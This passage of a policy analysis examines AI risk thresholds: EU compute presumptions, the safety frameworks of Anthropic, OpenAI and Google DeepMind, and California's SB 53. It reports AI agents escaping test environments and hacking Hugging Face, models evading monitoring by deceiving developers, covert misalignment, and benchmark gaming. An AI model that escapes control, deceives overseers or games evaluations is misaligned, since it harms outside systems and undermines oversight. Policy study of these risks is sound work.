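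"More than 30" is the better figure to use because it is more recent and fits Bertuzzi's report that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months. It is still an estimate by outsiders, because many developers do not publish their training compute. The official list that Article 52 requires could draw on developers' confidential notifications.

### How efficiency changes what the number means

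Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would take about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two.

After roughly two years and seven months, the requirement would fall to 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission's guidelines begin to treat a language model as general-purpose. By then, a model as capable as those the lawmakers had in mind could be among the smallest that the rules on general-purpose models cover.

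The estimate is uncertain, and efficiency may not improve equally for every ability. But even if efficiency only tripled each year, the compute required would fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in two years, roughly a ninth of the threshold.

The same trend makes models at the threshold more capable. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP two years later would be about as capable as one trained with 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP using the original methods. Yet it may no longer be among the most advanced, because the leading developers can use the same methods with more compute.

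People who call the threshold outdated can therefore mean opposite things. The threshold is becoming too low if the class is meant to cover only the few leading models, but too high if it is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger. The act's definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced ones, which supports having the Commission raise the threshold. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better model appears.

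Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which some US rules use, would relieve smaller developers and let the AI Office concentrate on fewer models. However, after two years of sixfold annual gains in training efficiency, a model just under the new threshold would be about as capable as one trained with 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP using the original methods. Its developer would have no duties under Article 55 unless the Commission designated the model. For some risks, regulating one more model of a widely available kind may prevent little harm, which could support the higher threshold. But applying this marginal-risk reasoning to every release can let total risk grow.

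### Is compute still worth using?

The best argument for a compute presumption is that compute can be estimated before a model's abilities can be tested. Tests require at least a partly trained model, and some dangerous abilities may appear only after users have found new ways to apply it. A regulator can also check the developer's compute estimate against chip purchases, cloud bills and training logs.

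The presumption also means the Commission does not have to prove that each large model is dangerous before safeguards apply. If it did, a developer could delay regulation by withholding test results.

Critics can fairly object that the 10^25 FLOP threshold covers some models that do not need the extra rules. A company using 35% of the capacity of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, would reach it in about 33 days. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost around $16 million. As chips become faster and cheaper, more companies will be able to afford such a run, including some whose models are well behind the leaders.

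Rebuttal should help these companies, but only imperfectly, because they have to prepare detailed evidence and comply while they wait for a decision. If they are rejected, they could ask an EU court to review the decision. The burden of wrongly including a model is limited, since the act requires testing and mitigation but doesn't ban the model, and the guidelines call for measures proportionate to the risk.

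Missing a dangerous model could be much worse, and some training methods make this more likely. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The guidelines count the compute used to generate those outputs if the data is private, but not the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose training the larger model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, generating the data took 10^24 and training the smaller model took 2 × 10^24. The total counted for the smaller model would be 3 × 10^24, less than a third of the threshold, even though its abilities depend on a model well above the threshold.

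A model can also become more capable after training by using software tools or more compute on each answer, and training compute measures neither. The Commission could designate such a model, but it would first have to notice it without the automatic notification that makes the presumption useful.

These weaknesses are a reason to add other triggers while keeping the compute threshold, which gives early warning. Article 51 already allows something close to Koessler and colleagues' combination of a compute filter and capability triggers. The Commission could adopt capability benchmarks that would require developers to notify it of highly capable models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP and make it easier for developers of weaker models above that threshold to rebut the presumption. Companies might train models to score just below a benchmark, so the Commission would have to update its tests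 and keep some of them private. That would take more staff and expertise than raising the compute threshold, but a higher threshold alone would not catch small, highly capable models.

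## Do thresholds that AI developers set for themselves hold?

Thresholds that AI developers set for themselves have held when the required safeguards were not too burdensome. The developers write the thresholds, judge whether a model has crossed them and decide when to revise them. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, before reaching the levels at which that promise would have been hardest to keep. Developers know their own models best and can correct a bad threshold within weeks, but outsiders rarely see enough evidence to tell whether a developer changed a threshold to correct it or to keep up with competitors.

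### The Seoul commitments

The 16 AI developers that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 agreed to publish their thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the commitments also left the method of assessing risk largely undefined. A company could therefore nominally comply by setting a threshold so vague that nobody could show a model had crossed it.

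METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 developers' published safety policies in 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine of the policies had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Laws such as California's SB 53 now require large developers to publish such policies.

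### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set capability thresholds, but not for the same risks. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the table summarizes the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026.

| Risk | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training; separately, replacing the rare experts needed to design new weapons | High: meaningful help for novices making known threats. Critical: enabling experts to create highly dangerous new ones | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add severe expected harm |
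| Cyberattacks | None | High: removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: breaking into many well-defended critical systems without human help | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
| AI research | Replacing all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | High: as useful as giving every researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated research | AI progress well above historical rates, or full automation of a research team's work |

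At OpenAI, a model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind requires a documented case that the risk is acceptable before it releases a model that has reached a threshold.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company maintains a set of protections called ASL-3 once a model crosses the first biological threshold. These include programs called classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, and controls against theft of the model. For automated AI research, the company plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, tests of its models' goals and behavior, and published reports with outside review.

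Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the final decisions internally, and none of them needs a public authority to approve an exception. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each risk report and the development plans that depend on it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that chooses some of the directors, must also approve. The officer decides how to interpret the policy, and the board can change it after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, senior leaders decide and a board committee oversees the process. At Google DeepMind, internal governance bodies decide.

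### How much judgment the wording leaves

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". To apply it, the company has to estimate how much damage attackers would do with and without the model, then decide what counts as severe. OpenAI's "High" threshold includes automating "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". Testers can check for this on a simulated network, though they still have to decide which defenses are reasonable. Anterola and colleagues note that a model could cross OpenAI's threshold, which concerns what a model can do, without crossing Google DeepMind's, which concerns the resulting harm.

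Anthropic has no threshold for cyber capabilities. In its 2025 policy, it said that these capabilities might pose serious risks but that the right threshold was unclear, and it dropped the category when it rewrote the policy in 2026. The company still tests for cyber capabilities, but it has not committed to any particular safeguard in response to the results.

The first biological threshold in Anthropic's policy covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use a weapon. The company found it hard to judge whether a model meets this threshold. Anthropic (2026) explained when announcing its rewritten policy that its models now pass most quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the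 results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

A threshold stated as a number can still be ambiguous. Part of Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress, defined as two years' normal progress in one year. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by nine, a year at double the pace would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

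In July Anthropic also clarified that AI would not cross the threshold by keeping progress steady when progress would otherwise have slowed to half its earlier pace. AI would have doubled the pace relative to what would have happened without it, but Anthropic meant the threshold to capture runaway acceleration. The company conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

### The promise to pause

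The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks below acceptable levels.

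The version of February 24, 2026 replaced this with a set of measures that Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do, and a stricter set that it recommends for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic publicly grades itself on a roadmap of safety goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change:

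- Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others that a threshold had been crossed and that they should act.
- Governments were giving priority to competitiveness and growth over safety.
- Some safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organization RAND had described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

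Anthropic also argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. An executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some people now consider developers' safety commitments worthless, and asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

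Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, replied that the company had always been free to revise the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) explains that Anthropic had warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have thought the commitments were firmer. In the LessWrong discussion of the piece, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

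Both accounts can be true. The company made the promise publicly but could always revise it. People may still have relied on it when deciding where to work or whether to press for regulation. Dropping it openly was better than leaving it in place with no intention of honoring it. Dropping it also showed that the promise gave outsiders no protection once competition made it harder to keep.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

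Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

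Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival has weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic rewrote the policy to prepare for. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing". If a competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. If every developer followed this rule, none could be the first to lower its safeguards, but a single developer that ignored it could allow all the others to lower theirs.

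Google DeepMind expresses a milder version of the same idea in its framework, acknowledging that its safeguards will protect society effectively only if other developers provide similar protection.

### Anthropic's risk report and its outside review

Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The August 2026 report covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

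An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low. It acknowledges that the models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, and that their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

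The part of this argument that rests on limited capability weakens with every new model. Anthropic is cautious about relying on safeguards instead. It considers severe, hidden misalignment across a model's behavior very unlikely, but thinks it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

Anthropic reported that AI progress was accelerating by less than the factor of two it had set as its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and written with access to unpublished material, agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by July 15. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report and that most of the relevant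 researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on the models it already had. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

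Counting expected progress makes sense for an early warning, because the research behind a trend is already finished by the time the trend is visible in test results. But it also makes the judgment harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid giving away information that could speed up other developers.

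It is also unclear what crossing the threshold requires of Anthropic, which said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a highly capable model, but a finding about future models may not put any current model in that class. The industry-wide recommendations at this level include security against well-resourced states, which Anthropic has not promised to achieve alone.

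### A common minimum

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that would apply to every developer, along with a shared way of measuring them. Companies could still set stricter ones. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the threshold would be an amount of expected harm, calculated for each type of attack as

*expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.*

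Suppose criminals attempt one kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million of harm, for a total of $50 million. With an AI model available to the public, they make 1,500 attempts and 8% succeed, for a total of $120 million. The model adds $70 million of expected harm a year.

The method then adjusts for how the developer releases the model. If offering it only to vetted customers cut the added harm to a fifth, the figure would be $14 million. If publishing its parameters for anyone to download raised the harm by half, the figure would be $105 million. Under a common threshold of $50 million, the developer would need stronger safeguards to release the model publicly, but not to offer it to vetted customers.

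A shared calculation would expose the assumptions that each company now makes privately, but it would not resolve disagreements about them. Many attacks have several stages that must all succeed. A ten-stage attack succeeds about 11% of the time if each stage has an 80% chance of success, and about 35% of the time if each has a 90% chance. Small disagreements about a model's abilities can therefore produce large differences in estimates of expected harm.

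The data are also poor. One estimate puts the annual cost of cybercrime at $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons.

They consider a common minimum easier to set for AI research, because all three companies already have thresholds that a common measure of the pace of progress could cover. The dispute over whether Anthropic had reached a twofold speedup suggests that even with this measure, people could disagree about results close to the threshold. A common minimum would still make it harder for a company to present a weak threshold as equivalent to a rival's strong one. Making it binding would require an oversight body that could audit and penalize companies.

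### The case for letting developers set thresholds

Self-set thresholds have changed what companies do. Anthropic developed better classifiers for biological and chemical weapons to meet its ASL-3 standard. In May 2025, it applied the safeguards even though it could not tell whether its models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that legislators later drew on these frameworks.

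Competition can sometimes encourage safety. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says that after a few do so, other companies take much more interest in those practices.

Developers can also correct mistakes quickly. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, while the EU has not changed its compute threshold. One of the 2026 revisions gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, so revisions do not always weaken a policy.

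Anthropic has also held back a model when its thresholds did not clearly require it to. In November 2026 it delayed the release of a new model by six weeks and restricted employees' use of it while it improved safeguards against misuse and unauthorized actions such as hacking. Amodei said the delay could be longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The delay followed a summer in which models from several companies had escaped their test environments and, in some cases, hacked outside systems. It weakens the argument that competition rules out any unilateral restraint, because it shows that a leading developer can pause briefly. But the company controls when the pause starts and ends.

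Letting a company judge its own compliance is a weakness even when the company is candid. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities (Anthropic (2026)). Its conclusion that these lapses posed minimal risk may be right, but it was assessing its own failure to meet the requirements.

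### Evidence or pressure?

Developers revise a threshold in response to evidence when new findings about a model, a threat or a safeguard change the estimated risk, and in response to pressure when the estimated risk is the same but keeping the threshold has become more burdensome. Many revisions are a response to both.

| Anthropic's revision | Sign of evidence | Sign of pressure |
|---|---|---|
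| October 2024: interval between full evaluations extended from three months to six | Frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests | The company had just missed a deadline |
| May 2025: sophisticated insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | Misuse by many ordinary users seemed a greater biological threat than theft by staff | The company had to meet the standard that same month |
| February 2026: promise to pause removed | Tests gave ambiguous answers | Rivals were advancing and governments were not acting |
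| July 2026: steady progress excluded from the AI research threshold | Discussion had exposed an ambiguity in the definition | The company was close to the threshold |

Anthropic's February revision looks mostly like a response to pressure. Two weeks earlier, the company had acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the AI research threshold then in force. Ambiguous test results are a good reason to rewrite a threshold, but they do not show that the models are safer.

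The strongest defense of revising a threshold under pressure is that a developer that pauses alone could increase total risk by leaving the lead to less careful developers. Such a revision can still be justified because this defense is about risk, but it needs evidence about what rivals would do during a pause and how much worse their safeguards are.

For an outsider to judge a revision, a company would need to publish:

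- the old and new wording, with dates
- test results from before the change, and whether any existing or planned model would have crossed the old threshold
- the conditions for loosening a threshold, set before any model comes close to it
- who approved the change, who objected, and which product launches or investment rounds were pending
- the opinion of a reviewer who saw the unredacted evidence and was free to disagree in public

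Anthropic documents changes to its commitments well. It keeps old versions of its policy and a log of changes, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of past goals. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of becoming at least as good as the outside researchers it pays at finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. It set a deadline of January 1, 2027, and recorded the goal as complete on October 6, 2026. Anyone can check that the company did not change the deadline to fit the result, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

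The policy requires no comparable record when Anthropic loosens a threshold. Anthropic must publish and log each change, but it need not state in advance what evidence would justify one or show how its current models would have fared under the old wording. METR's review comes closest to the independent opinion an outsider would need, but it assesses a risk report, not a revision to the policy, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from it.

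## What do disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 make binding?

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a policy on catastrophic risk and to follow it, but it does not define an unacceptable level of risk. Each developer writes its own thresholds and must follow them until it publishes new ones. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. By early December a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of at least three violations, but public reports showed no penalty under the act. Figures from Anthropic suggest that some leading models already fall below the act's compute threshold.

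### Who the act covers

The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

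Under SB 53, smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earned $400 million would have these duties but face no fine under the act for ignoring them.

### A definition of catastrophe without a probability

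The act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
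- evade the control of its developer or user

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk sets a severity threshold. The act doesn't specify how likely the harm must be before the risk is "material", and it doesn't make a model that poses such a risk illegal. The definition only determines which dangers a developer's policy must address and which incidents the developer may have to report.

One exclusion lets a developer disregard the risk from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. The developer cannot use this exclusion to dismiss a weapons risk on the grounds that a competitor's model already gives the same answers. Many developers' own assessments of marginal risk allow that comparison.

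### Binding a developer to its own words

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including setting capability thresholds and the safeguards that follow from them, using outside assessors, and managing risks from models it uses internally. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

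Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that can help novices make a pathogen until outside testers approve its safeguards, while another promises only to consider outside advice. If each considers the advice but releases such a model without the testers' approval, only the first has broken the law. The act therefore makes a precise promise more valuable to the public and riskier for the company that makes it.

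SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Nobody outside the company has to approve the change, and the act does not say what counts as a good justification. Nothing in the act prevents a developer from withdrawing a promise to pause, as Anthropic did almost two months after the act took effect.

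Having to publish a justification still makes it harder for developers to make changes quietly. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what they removed as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A false statement about compliance is a separate violation unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

Each violation can cost up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.2% of revenue. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for the same company would be at least €15 million.

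### Reports and whistleblowers

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. There are four kinds of critical incident:

- someone obtains or alters a model's parameters without authorization, and this leads to death or injury
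- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The fourth kind is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These documents are exempt from public records requests, but the office will publish anonymized information about incidents every year from 2027.

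The act protects employees who are responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents when they report violations or serious dangers. If such an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. These employees could give the attorney general evidence of broken promises, which outsiders could rarely detect from published documents.

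### The alternative of banning unreasonable risk

California's legislature had earlier passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A company that followed its own policy could still have broken the law if the remaining risk was unreasonable.

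SB 1047 contained no probability limit either. A court would have had to decide what was reasonable, probably in a dispute about a particular model, so its ban was what Kaplow calls a standard. It would have stopped companies from choosing their own acceptance limit but left them less certain about what they could release.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same figure of 10^26 operations. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 before it passed.

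New York made a similar change within a single bill. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and lowered the penalties but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days.

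| Law or bill | What limits a release | Maximum penalty for a first violation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | A ban on unreasonable risk of critical harm | 10% of the cost of the training compute | Vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | A ban on unreasonable risk of critical harm | $10 million | Replaced by the amended version |
| SB 53 | The developer's own framework | $1 million | In force |
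| RAISE Act, as amended | The developer's own framework | $1 million | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

Illinois has enacted its own law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, groups it with the California and New York laws because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The report calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

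That argument is stronger against detailed technical rules than against a ban on unreasonable risk. Such a ban doesn't specify a test or a safeguard, so what counts as unreasonable can change with the technology.

### Enforcement in the first year

The most detailed public accusation under SB 53 came in September 2026 from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In May OpenAI had published the framework that the act requires, in which it said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the documents OpenAI published with three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra.

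OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. It describes the newer document as explaining how its practices align with regulatory requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

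The dispute partly depends on facts that only OpenAI has. If it assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, the question would be whether its published summaries left out required results. If it never assigned them, it would have more trouble showing that it followed its framework. The promise is specific enough for a court to check, even though OpenAI chose it. If a court found three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

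The case also shows how a company can separate the policy it is legally bound by from the one that mainly guides its decisions. SB 53 requires only one framework. A cautious legal department might keep that document brief and put the more ambitious commitments elsewhere, where breaking them would not automatically violate the act. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said of the companies, ["It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."](#)

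Attorney General Rob Bonta has taken stronger action over a different problem. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) reports that Bonta sued the company in November.

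The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators detailed information. The state still has to prove these allegations.

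The complaint's cover page cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes rather than SB 53. SB 53 could still matter in the case, because the unfair-competition law also allows claims based on violations of other laws. The older laws let the state ask a court to order changes at the company, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines.

SB 53's definition of a critical incident may also not cover the Hugging Face attack. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody has reported either. The attack could still qualify if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Proving that would be much harder than proving that an AI system broke into another company's computers. The severity threshold therefore excludes some of the near misses most useful to a regulator.

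### Does the 10^26 line still work?

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Kaplan added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run and in all later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) and other material modifications. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, below the act's threshold of 10^26. If the developer later uses another 2 × 10^25 on an update, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26, and the updated model becomes a frontier model.

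Anthropic's figure apparently uses a similarly broad count. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. If so, most of the 2026 Claude models were not frontier models under the act.

Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer, because one model above 10^26 operations is enough to qualify. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the company's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded that threshold. But the main duties apply model by model. SB 53 does not require a framework, a risk summary or incident reports for a model below the threshold, even if the developer is large and the model is among the world's best. It only encourages developers to report incidents involving such models.

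The whistleblower rules are broader, covering catastrophic risks from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes. An Anthropic employee could therefore have legal protection when reporting a danger from a smaller model, even though SB 53 would not require the company to assess that danger. Anthropic publishes risk reports anyway, but it could stop doing so for these models without violating the act.

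Efficiency gains will widen the gap. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed the act would have taken about 1.2 × 10^25 by the time of Kaplan's disclosure, which is above the EU's threshold but far below California's.

The act also does not mention the compute used to generate training data, so distilled models can more easily stay under its threshold. The European Commission's guidelines count part of this compute.

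Kaplan's article mainly discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers use it, among other measurements, to set common limits on their progress. Replacing SB 53's compute count with pretraining loss would capture gains in efficiency that the count misses, but it would leave out the abilities a model acquires through reinforcement learning, which the count at least partly captures.

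The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the act's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold makes it easy for developers to tell in advance, but it has been hard for outsiders to verify, since outside estimates of Anthropic's compute were usually wrong. The department can only advise, and the legislature would have to change the threshold.

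Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations would be less burdensome in California than it is in Europe, because the $500 million revenue test would still exempt smaller companies from the most demanding duties. The law could also cover any general-purpose model from a large frontier developer if the model is as capable as the developer's covered models. That would follow capability more closely, but the developer would usually be the first to know that a model qualified.

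### Can a company promise little and comply?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that nothing in the act stops a company from saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company that has promised more can drop the promise by publishing an updated policy.

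The text of the act largely supports this reading. A framework that left out one of the required subjects could be unlawful, but the act sets no minimum for what a company must do about each subject. The act doesn't require a company to promise mitigation in its framework, but a company that does so must carry it out. ARI therefore goes slightly too far when it says that SB 53 contains no requirement to mitigate a substantial risk in a deployed system.

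ARI also objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It therefore expects enforcement only in fairly egregious cases. It also complains that no agency can update the rules or respond to an emergency. It considers slow updating a bigger problem for a federal law than for a California one, because California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year.

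The main defense of SB 53 is that governments do not yet know enough to write good standards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, argues that acting too early could entrench bad policies, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious harm. The act lets companies, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them. Governments can then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write later rules.

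This is a good reason to prefer disclosure to a fixed numerical limit that nobody could calculate reliably. It is a weaker defense of SB 53 as written, because the act gives the state documents to read and penalties for false ones, but no routine power to test models or require an outside audit. The complaint against OpenAI alleges that even subpoenas produced mostly public material and redacted messages.

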